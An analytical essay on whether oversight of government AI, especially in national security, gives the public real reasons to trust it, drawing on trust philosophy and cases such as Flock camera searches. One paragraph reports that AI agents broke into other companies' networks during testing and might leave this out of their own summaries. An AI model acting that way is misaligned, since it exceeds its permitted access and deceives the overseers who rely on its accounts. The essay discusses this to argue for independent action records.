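# Measuring whether oversight reforms give the public reason to trust government use of AI

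## Background: how governments use AI and who checks that use

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to the public bodies that check how democratic governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including the system's inputs and outputs and the other software it used.

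OpenAI wrote that it would judge the initiative by whether reviewers do their duty better and whether the public gains "stronger reasons to trust" that officials use AI as intended. An initiative could pass one test and fail the other. For example, an auditor with better software might catch more misuse but describe it only in a classified annex, so the public would learn nothing. "Reasons to trust" here means evidence available to the public that would be less likely to appear if an agency were misusing its systems, not a feeling of trust.

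OpenAI named no measure for either test, such as a count of reviews or a survey, and gave no baseline for comparing later results. Findings that reviewers reach with the new tools "will remain available only to authorized government officials". That rule is sensible for classified records, but it leaves open how the public would get stronger reasons to trust government use of AI.

Like OpenAI, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ties oversight to trust. OMB, which supervises federal agencies, put "public trust" in the title of its April 2025 memorandum on AI.

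### How much AI the US government uses

The fullest public count of AI uses in the US government comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects a yearly inventory from federal agencies. The inventories began under an executive order in Donald Trump's first term, and Congress later wrote them into law (Langevin, *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, 2025). The latest inventory, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses for 2025. That is about 70% more than the 2,133 uses for 2024 reported in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Some outlets, including Government Executive in *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), reported a 105% rise because they used a smaller 2024 count of 1,757.

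The count includes uses that are not in operation. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Part of the growth also comes from a change in reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase reflected a change in what the agency reported rather than a large change in how it used AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Excluding NASA, the total still grew by about 1,000.

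The inventory's entries range from machine translation for border officers to a system under development at the Federal Bureau of Prisons that would assess how likely new inmates are to misbehave. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, complain that descriptions are typically one sentence long and rarely more than a paragraph. Readers can learn that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but little about whether officials use it only for that purpose.

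The inventory covers almost no national security uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Every other agency may leave out AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal term for government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Agencies may also withhold an entry from the public version where disclosure law allows, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

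The count of 3,611 leaves out a large part of government AI use, including all use of GenAI.mil. The Pentagon announced this portal to commercial AI models in December 2025 and intended it for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors (Kampmark, 2026, *Perilous surrender*).

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required security agencies to make an internal list of their high-impact AI uses every year and report it to the president's national security adviser. In June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which replaced the Biden memorandum behind that framework. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum has no equivalent set of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards.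 The gap may be temporary, because NSPM-11 requires officials to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

### Who the overseers are

From here on, "overseer" means a body with legal authority to check an agency. Most overseers got their powers long before current AI systems existed, and those powers cover the agency or programme, whatever technology it uses. The table lists the main overseers.

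| Overseer | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US departments and agencies | In law, all the agency's records. The heads of some security departments may halt an inquiry on national security grounds, and Congress must hear of it | Audit reports and a half-yearly report, without the classified parts |
| Committees of Congress | Whatever they can obtain by request or subpoena. Intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees informed | Hearings and reports, normally after the executive has cleared any classified passages |
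| Courts | Ordinary courts see what the parties bring, and the government may claim that evidence is a state secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sees classified applications, usually with only the government present | Reasoned rulings. The surveillance court's appear only after declassification review |
| The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency for counterterrorism programmes | Classified records of those programmes | Reports, as far as the protection of classified information allows |
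| Commissioners abroad, such as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Surveillance warrants before they take effect, and agency records during inspections | A yearly report to the prime minister, who may remove harmful passages before Parliament gets it |

All of these overseers can see more than they are allowed to publish, and the executive usually has a say in what they release about secret matters. In an example from outside AI, the Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2014, after the executive had blacked out parts of the summary. The full report is more than 6,000 pages long and is still classified.

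Even unclassified findings can take months to reach the public. An inspector general has a month after each half-year to send a report to the head of the agency. The agency head then has 30 days to pass it to Congress and 60 more to release it to the public, as the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, explains in *Oversight diminished* (2026). Agency heads may not edit the report, but they can delay its release.

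### Their condition in 2026

Several American oversight bodies have been weakened. President Trump has fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments, according to the Partnership for Public Service. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) puts the total across the government at nearly 20. By the end of May 2026, inspector general offices in Cabinet departments had on average 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, they issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024.

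The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the three steepest falls in investigative reports, each of more than half. This makes it unlikely that the number of reports fell because there was less to find. A count of reports is still a crude measure, since one report may cover a whole department and another a single building. None of the figures is specific to AI, but the same offices would have to audit their departments' AI systems.

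Inspectors general need access to records as well as staff, and a legal right to all records is less useful when an agency resists handing them over. In March 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security wrote to Congress that the department's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications", in a letter that the advocacy group Public Citizen quotes in *Undoing Accountability*.

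The privacy board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, which it has lacked since early 2025. The president removed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten when the chair was already due to leave, which left only Beth Williams. The Record reported that without a quorum the board cannot open or close projects, although its staff may continue work the board had already approved. LeBlanc told Just Security that Williams can make statements in her own name but cannot issue a board report.

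The *Events and Press* page of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lists two staff reports from 2026. One is broadly favourable to a large surveillance programme. The other concludes that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". Some criticism therefore still reaches the public, although a bipartisan board has not voted to endorse it.

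LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district court held in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that decision while it considered the case. It then put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court ruling on another agency, according to the case history that Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) compiled in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The Supreme Court ruled for the president on 29 June 2026, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*. The board's own case seems to have still been open in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The outcome matters because the public has less reason to trust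 a favourable report from the board if its members could lose their posts over an unfavourable one.

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is in a similar but less serious position. It had only an acting head in spring 2026 (GAO Office of Inspector General, 2026).

OpenAI proposes to equip bodies like these. Better software might let a smaller staff read more records, but it cannot give a body a quorum or make a department grant access to its files.

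### Five kinds of oversight reform

An oversight reform is a change in the powers, access, tools, staff or reporting duties of those who check a government's conduct. Most proposals for AI fall into five kinds: prior approval, record-keeping, audit, public reporting, and redress for the people affected.

Prior approval means that an agency must satisfy some check before it uses a system. Canada requires an impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. The 2024 American framework required security agencies to assess the risks of a high-impact system, test it in realistic conditions, and not use it if it failed. The protection therefore depends on which systems count as high-impact. American civilian agencies had until early April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. FedScoop found that some agencies removed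 the label from some of their systems around that date. Another 110 uses are in a category for systems that appeared high-impact but that the agency decided were not. Some of those decisions may well be right, but outsiders have little information with which to judge them.

Record-keeping rules require an agency to keep what a later reviewer would need, such as the instructions an official gave to an AI system, the system's output and the decision that followed. OpenAI's proposed tools fall into this category, and they depend on the agency having kept those records.

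An audit is a check after the fact by someone other than the people who run the system. Rules differ considerably on how independent that person must be. The 2024 White House framework called for a reviewer with no direct part in developing the system, but allowed the agency's own chief AI officer to fill that role. OMB uses a multiple-choice question to ask civilian agencies whether a high-impact use has had an independent review.

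Public reporting lets outsiders see some of this, for example through the AI inventory and the publication of waivers. A waiver is an official's permission to skip a required safeguard. Civilian agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. The 2024 framework called for only yearly totals from the defence and intelligence agencies, so the public would have learned how often officials waived safeguards, but not where or why.

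Redress gives affected people a way to object. Sanders and Schneier think France has gone furthest in providing it. Under a 2016 law, French authorities must tell people when an algorithm has automated a decision about them, and those people can appeal to a human reviewer. People can only contest a decision they know about, so redress is hard to extend to secret programmes. The 2024 framework provided for notice and appeal where AI affected the government's own personnel, but it listed neither among the safeguards for high-impact uses, which included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist.

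### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Much of this drew mainly specialist attention until early 2026, when a contract dispute brought it into the news. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence (the administration's title is secretary of war), ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court record. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days, and on 26 February the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk",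 and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

The quarrel was about who sets the limits on a government's use of AI, and the underlying problem was who would notice a breach. If a contract allows every lawful use, the law sets the only limits, and the public depends on overseers to find out whether officials keep to them. A company can add its own restrictions, but it may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. OpenAI, which also supplies the department, announced three restrictions in its own agreement, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and restated them in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In the August pledge, OpenAI wrote that overseeing the government is not its role and should not be. NSPM-11 weakened the strongest sanction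 a supplier might have. It bars vendors from disabling systems that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The department relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the statute covers. Anthropic said it disagreed and was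 considering further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

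## Trust, trustworthiness and reasons to trust

OpenAI set a goal of giving the public stronger reasons to trust officials. This differs from making people trust officials more and from making officials behave better. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution to do what it is supposed to do without checking for themselves. An institution is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do, whatever they think of it. A reason to trust is public evidence that would be less likely to exist if officials were misusing AI.

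The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry also treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. It adds that trust can be warranted by being well-grounded, which means the trusted party is trustworthy, or by being justified, which means the trust rests on good evidence. A citizen's trust can be one without the other. For example, an auditor might examine a welfare agency's fraud-detection software thoroughly but, by bad luck, draw a sample that contains none of the abuses. A citizen who trusts the agency after reading that audit has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Trusting an honest agency because of its logo would be well-grounded but not justified.

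### Four combinations

The table gives one government example for each combination of trust and trustworthiness, none of which concerns AI. Three come from *Trust in Government Redux* (2022), in which the political scientist Pippa Norris compared survey answers about trust in government with expert ratings of how well each country is governed. The fourth, a case of misplaced mistrust, comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009).

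| | The institution does what people rely on it to do | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Norway, Sweden and Denmark: good expert ratings and high trust | China and Vietnam: poor expert ratings and very high stated trust |
| **People do not trust it** | Britain's MMR vaccination programme: some parents wrongly thought the vaccine more dangerous than measles | Lebanon: poor expert ratings and very low trust |

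The entry for China and Vietnam is the least secure. Norris points out that people in a repressive state may tell an interviewer they trust the government because they are afraid to say otherwise. Both countries have also had fast economic growth, which their citizens could see for themselves.

Trust, trustworthiness and public evidence can each change while the other two stay the same. The scare over MMR lowered trust in a vaccine that was as safe as before. If an agency quietly began feeding its fraud-detection system data it had no authority to use, it would become less trustworthy, but public opinion and the public record would not change. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum, the public lost a source of evidence about the surveillance programmes it reviews, although those programmes may have carried on exactly as before and most people have probably never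 heard of the board.

### What it means to trust a government

Many philosophers hold that trust is more than a willingness to rely on someone. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". On her account, people who trust leave something they care about within another person's reach and count on that person's goodwill to keep it safe. Goodwill separates trust from mere reliance. For example, Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were relying on his routine rather than his goodwill.

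Baier also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing and leaves the other some discretion over how to look after it. This explains why overreach is a breach of trust. Baier writes that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, "however great his good will". An agency that uses a translation tool on people it has no authority to monitor fails in the same way, even if it hopes to prevent a crime.

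Goodwill is a more plausible part of trust in a babysitter than of trust in a ministry. Even between individuals, defining trust by goodwill has problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, adds an objection specific to officials. Someone waiting for a friend in a café expects the friend to turn up partly because the friend knows they are waiting. An official who responded to a citizen's dependence in that personal way would be corrupt, because officials should decide cases on the facts. Faulkner concludes that trust in government should be "predictive", a belief that officials will do what people rely on them to do. The definition of trust used here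 leaves out goodwill for the same reason.

The political theorist Russell Hardin based trust on interests instead. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he wrote that a person trusts someone because she thinks he has reasons of his own to look after her interests (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). He wants the relationship to continue, so her interests become part of his, which Hardin called encapsulated interest. Few citizens know anything about the interests of the people who run a government database, let alone have a relationship with them that those people want to keep. Hardin therefore thought trust in government was "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies (quoted in Faulkner).

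Critics think it is too strong to say that trust in government is impossible. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, accepts only that it may be overrated. Faulkner argues that citizens can have grounds for trusting officials without being able to calculate anyone's interests.

Hardin's account is still useful here, because oversight changes officials' interests. If misuse of a system is likely to come out and end careers, officials have an interest in keeping to the rules, and a citizen can know that without knowing the officials. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument Faulkner discusses, thinks that no set of rules can remove all discretion from officials, but that officials like the public to think well of them and so have a motive to prove reliable. Both motives depend on somebody seeing what officials do, and in a secret programme that has to be overseers, because the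 public sees very little.

Levi (2022), in *The Obligations of Government & the Responsibilities of the Governed*, would rather people rely on institutional arrangements that make officials act in the public's interest than on trust in government. That is sound advice, but it mostly shifts the problem from trusting officials to trusting the institutions that oversee them. Few citizens can check an inspector general's work, so they still have to decide whether to take the inspector's word.

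### Well-placed trust

O'Neill thinks that those who want to "rebuild" trust should aim instead for well-placed trust, which people give to the trustworthy and refuse to the untrustworthy. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," O'Neill said in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much.

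In her lecture on auditing, O'Neill asks whether a system of accountability improves conduct and whether it helps outsiders decide whom to trust. She thinks some systems do neither. When a system doesn't help outsiders, the reason is often that its documents are too hard to use. Patients sign consent forms that they cannot follow, and the signature protects the doctor from liability without informing the patient. Simplifying, however, loses information. A league table that ranks schools by exam passes is easy to read only because it treats a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other.

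O'Neill also observes that trust in institutions fell over the two or three decades in which they became more accountable, and is astonished that so few researchers had looked into why. Much else changed over that time, so this is weak evidence that accountability caused the decline, but it is a reason not to assume that more checking brings more trust.

Norris found that in 43 countries she classed as open, because they have free expression and independent media, people trusted their government more where experts rated it better on matters such as corruption and the rule of law. In 35 closed countries, trust did not rise with the quality of government, and people expressed more trust in the more autocratic states. Norris calls people cynical if they rate a government below its real performance and credulous if they rate it above. Her book *In Praise of Skepticism* recommends a sceptical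 trust between the two, based on an institution's record and on the safeguards against dishonesty. *Democracy and the Culture of Skepticism* (Cleary and Stokes, 2006), a study of Argentina and Mexico, also suggests that scepticism is more typical of well-functioning democracies than trust is.

The comparison covers whole countries at roughly one time, so it cannot show that good government caused the trust. Its division between open and closed countries is also crude, putting Brazil and Mexico in the same group as China. Among open countries with less schooling, the link between good government and trust mostly disappeared and sometimes reversed.

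Even so, the pattern is a reason for concern about secret programmes. The press in an open country may tell citizens a great deal about hospitals and almost nothing about a classified AI system. Their trust in that system may then be based on as little information as trust is in a closed country. Norris did not study single programmes, so extending her findings to them is an inference.

### Is a rise in trust a success?

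Suppose an agency publicises a new oversight scheme, and a survey then finds that trust in the agency has risen by ten points. The argument against calling this a success has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust is valuable when it tracks trustworthiness.
2. Publicity can raise trust without changing conduct.
3. So a rise in trust does not by itself show that anything has improved.

Most philosophers of trust would accept something like the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the benefits of trust, such as knowledge and cooperation, tend to come only when the trust is justified. Believing a liar, for example, yields no knowledge. There are exceptions. Parents who doubt that a teenager is trustworthy sometimes lend him the car anyway, hoping that their trust will make him more responsible. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the doctors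 without evidence, because it keeps her calm. Neither case applies easily to government AI. The teenager knows that his parents are taking a risk by trusting him, but an official running a classified system may never learn what the public thinks of it. The premise is reasonably safe if "when" is taken to mean "mostly when".

The second premise only requires that this is possible, and Madoff's career shows that a reputation can grow without honest conduct. Norris's closed countries fit too, although her data don't show how much of the stated trust comes from state media, from fear or from rising incomes. OpenAI's pledge is closer to the subject. The company announced it while the tools for reviewers were still a plan, so anyone whose trust rose on reading the announcement was responding to a promise. Measuring the size of such effects requires experiments.

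The conclusion follows from the second premise alone, and the first explains why it matters. But the conclusion is easy to overstate, because a rise in trust is some evidence of improvement where trust generally follows performance. That evidence is weaker the more easily publicity could produce the same rise, and it is close to its weakest when a survey is taken just after a publicity campaign.

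Someone who wants governments to aim for trust can reply that trust is useful whether or not it is well founded. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, recalls Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up weapons first and food next. She adds that the Second World War showed a government can survive food shortages if people trust its rationing. Faulkner cites the political theorist Patti Lenard's view that trust makes citizens willing to comply with laws more or less voluntarily. Officials in a democracy also answer to what people think, whether or not the evidence supports it. Mark Warren writes, in an essay summarised in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, that a government without trust "will be crippled in its capacity to lead".

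Low trust is harmful even when it is mistaken. Parents who refuse a safe measles vaccine leave their children exposed to the disease, however well the government runs the vaccination programme. An honest agency therefore has good reason to want the public's trust as well as to deserve it.

However, the benefits of public trust vary with the programme. A vaccination campaign fails without public cooperation, but a surveillance system can operate without the cooperation of the people being monitored. It does require legal authority and money, which legislators can withhold if voters object, so trust matters mainly as a source of political permission. If that permission rests on a false picture of the system, trust helps misuse continue. Officials who answer to public opinion also have a motive to manage it, which makes the second premise more worrying.

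### Available and possessed reasons

People can place trust well only if evidence reaches them. An available reason is public, such as an inspector general's audit on a government website. A possessed reason is one that a particular person knows about and can assess. A citizen may not possess an available reason because she has never heard of the audit, or because she read it but missed its weak point, such as the agency having chosen which files the auditors saw.

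Philosophers disagree about whether trust is justified only if the person who trusts has access to the reasons for it. Internalists think so. Externalists think it is enough that a reliable process produced the trust, even if the person could not describe that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a difficulty for each view. The difficulty for internalism is that reasons for trust are often too numerous and subtle for anyone to list. The difficulty for externalism is that people who make themselves seriously vulnerable seem to need to be able to defend the decision.

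Almost nobody reads overseers' reports. O'Neill's lecture suggests that people who haven't read them don't gain a reason to trust because others have. She says that fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, and that other people's trust is no substitute for evidence of trustworthiness. But relying on readers to have told you if something were wrong is different from copying their attitudes. People depend on the word of others for much of what they know, including their own date of birth.

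A citizen who has not read a report can reason that if it had been damning, a journalist or opposition politician would have publicized it and she would have heard. This is a real reason to trust, provided that competent people read the reports and speak up about bad news, and that the news reaches her. Very few readers can be enough. For example, once FedScoop's reporters noticed agencies dropping the "high-impact" label from some AI systems, everyone else could learn of it from them.

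Relying on others to read oversight findings fails if everybody assumes that somebody else is reading them. It is weaker for secret programmes, because the people who can read the full findings hold security clearances and are not allowed to discuss them. The public's reason to trust these programmes then depends on how free overseers are to publish unfavourable findings.

Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue that people are entitled by default to trust someone to do what a norm in force requires, without positive reasons, unless something counts against doing so. If they are right, a citizen may trust an agency to obey the law before any overseer has reported. But she has the same entitlement whether the agency is obeying the law or secretly breaking it. The entitlement may make her trust reasonable, but it is not a reason to trust in the sense used here, because it does not help her tell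 a good agency from a bad one.

### Trust that would fall if misuse rose

Trust that is well placed for good reasons would fall if misuse rose. For that to happen, misuse has to leave some trace that the public can see, the news has to reach people, and they have to change their minds in response. The level of trust alone is not enough to tell whether these conditions hold. If 60% of the public trusts an agency, the reason might be honest inspections or good advertising, and the difference might show only if the agency's conduct got worse.

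Changing people's minds may be the hardest part. Several philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey observe that trust tends to make people resist evidence against those they trust. Someone who trusts her brother will be slow to believe an accusation against him. Distrust can sustain itself in a similar way, so cynics may fail to notice an improvement.

Secrecy complicates such trust but does not rule it out. Baier proposed that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it does not depend on successful threats against the trusted party or successful cover-ups by that party. She allowed that some public ignorance is proper when people trust intelligence and security officers. Applied to AI, this means that people can reasonably go on trusting an agency after learning that it hides how its systems work, but not after learning that it hides its breaches of trust.

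A fall in trust after a scandal is encouraging, but it shows only that people respond to the misuse they hear about. A better overseer may lower trust by uncovering long-running abuses, even while conduct is improving. Evidence that trust is well placed therefore has to link trust to the actual amount of misuse, not only to the amount reported in the news.

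## What it means for a system to be used as intended

To link trust to the amount of misuse, someone has to count misuse, which requires knowing what the system was for. The legislature that authorised a system, the agency that bought it, the official who operates it, the company that supplies it and the minister who announced it may each have had a different purpose in mind. The same use can therefore be consistent with some of these purposes and contrary to others.

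### Whose intention counts

In Illinois, for example, licence-plate cameras photograph passing cars and store each plate with a time and place. The legislature approved such cameras in 2020 to help investigate expressway shootings, carjackings and other crimes. In 2023 it banned sharing the data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In August 2025 the secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that the camera company Flock Safety had given US Customs and Border Protection access to the state's data.

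Flock had a pilot programme with the border agency, so the supplier and the federal operator both intended this use. It conflicted with the Flock chief executive's public denial that the company had federal contracts. Giannoulias called it a clear violation of state law. But an Associated Press report quoted by Capitol Fax (2025) noted that he had not said the border agency was looking for immigration-related information, and Illinois Times reported a suggestion that it may have been investigating human trafficking. If the law depends on the purpose of a search, a record that the agency had access isn't enough to establish whether anyone broke it.

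A system is used as intended when only permitted people use it, for permitted purposes and within permitted limits. The law, contract or published policy that states the system's purpose determines what is permitted. An official's private aims don't count, and neither do a supplier's unless a contract adopts them. If a law and a public promise conflict, an overseer should report breaches of each separately. A use that breaks only the promise still matters to citizens, because many more of them will have heard the promise than read the law.

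### Intended purpose, lawful use and lists of banned uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely lets the supplier decide what counts as intended use. Article 3 defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the conditions set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A reviewer can therefore compare how the system was used with a description written in advance. However, if that description is broad, few uses would count as departures from it, and a police force could follow the instructions exactly while exceeding its own legal powers. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

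Contracts that allow any lawful use leave it to the law to determine what counts as intended use. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its Gemini models. Days later, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use" (The Washington Times, 2026). Under such terms, the limits change whenever the law changes or government lawyers reinterpret it, and nobody has to amend the contract or tell the public.

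Under an extra restriction in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, the company's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Because of the word "intentionally", the restriction does not seem to cover careless surveillance, or surveillance that an AI system carries out without being asked. A reviewer also needs evidence of what an official meant to do, which a log of searches rarely contains.

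OpenAI has published principles listing uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and evading the law or oversight. Its definition of mass surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so a programme with legal authority and some constraints might fall outside that part of the definition, however many people it monitors. Other parts would still apply, such as the ban on retaliating against people for exercising their rights.

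It is hard for outsiders to tell which limits are in the contract itself, and they can't count departures from limits they aren't allowed to read. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document, released after a freedom of information lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and promised to provide the correct one, without saying when. The Intercept also concluded that the agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal, whereas OpenAI says that its restrictions are in the signed text. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts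 Reveal* (2026) adds that the government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight".

### Five kinds of departure

The use of an AI system can depart from its stated authority in five ways: the system may be used for a new purpose, by unauthorised people, on the wrong targets, or without the required human judgment, or it may itself act in pursuit of something other than its instructions. These departures leave different traces, so a record that shows one kind may not show the others.

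To tell whether a system is being used for a new purpose, a reviewer needs the reason for each use and some way to check it. Flock asks officers to enter a reason in their own words. In Davidson, North Carolina, an officer logged a search as "Employment Background". When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, asked about the search, the police chief said that the force did not use the cameras to vet job applicants. According to the chief, the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order that had come to light during a background check, and the label was a "poor choice of words". A case number would have let a reviewer check that explanation against the police file.

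A reviewer can find use by unauthorised people by comparing the access log with a list of who had permission, but the log identifies the account, not who used it. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) traced 15 searches, with terms such as "locate alien", to two users with Atlanta police credentials. Proving who ran those searches would take login records or shift rosters.

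An access log may look normal even when officials use a system on the wrong people, because an officer can have permission and an approved purpose, such as fighting crime, but no good reason to pick a particular person. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had searched Flock's network using slurs or stereotypes about Romani people, in many cases without mentioning a suspected crime. Software can also pick the wrong person. *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024), given to Congress, cites a federal study in which some facial recognition systems misidentified Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as those of white men. To catch either problem, reviewers need a record of why the person was suspected and how the lead turned out.

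Officials can easily appear to follow a rule that requires human judgment. One who approves 500 recommendations in an hour, for example, spends only about seven seconds on each. Reviewers may also be subject to automation bias, which Laperruque describes as the tendency to assume that an automated system is right even when other evidence conflicts with it. A signature shows only that somebody clicked "approve", so it is less informative than a record of what the reviewer saw, how long they took and how often they rejected the system's recommendations.

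The last kind of departure may involve no human wrongdoing. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, can do things nobody asked for. The Intercept cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in a log of the instructions, and the model's own summary might leave out the break-in, so the reviewer needs an independent record of each action the agent took.

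The kinds can be hard to tell apart. In November 2026 San Diego learned that its police had searched license plate data on a domestic violence victim. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reproduces a local television report that an officer may have misused the cameras to track the victim. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) says internal affairs, the unit that investigates police officers, ran the searches on both an officer and the victim. In the television account an officer used the system for a private purpose, while in the Dispute Index's account the purpose may have been proper and the question is whether the victim should have been a target.

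### Flock's cameras

Flock's cameras use AI to recognise a car's plate, make, model and colour. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with the company, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Many agencies pool their data, so an officer in one state can search cameras in thousands of other places. The logs of these searches have become public mainly through records requests.

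*ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published by 404 Media in May 2025, reported on logs from Danville, Illinois. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock, the company that runs the camera network, and got the data by asking local officers.

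EFF later analysed millions of searches and found many that had little to do with serious crime. In Buford, Georgia, police for a school district of about 6,000 pupils ran more than 375 searches in 15 months, over half of their total, to check whether families lived in the district. Officers at 26 agencies used the network for noise complaints. The Buford schools defend the residency checks as protection against fraud, so these were proper uses by the operator's own standard. EFF, which campaigns against this kind of surveillance, judges searches by what police told the public. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, for example, the police chief had said the cameras helped with cases from theft to violent crime, but the force later used the network for employment checks and a complaint about music.

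Towns were sometimes responsible for the sharing. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), found that at least eight agencies in Washington state had enabled direct sharing with the Border Patrol. But Santa Cruz and several other Californian cities discovered that their data had gone into the national network without their officials' knowledge, although state law forbids sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies. Flock says that customers control what they share, but its chief executive admitted that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users.

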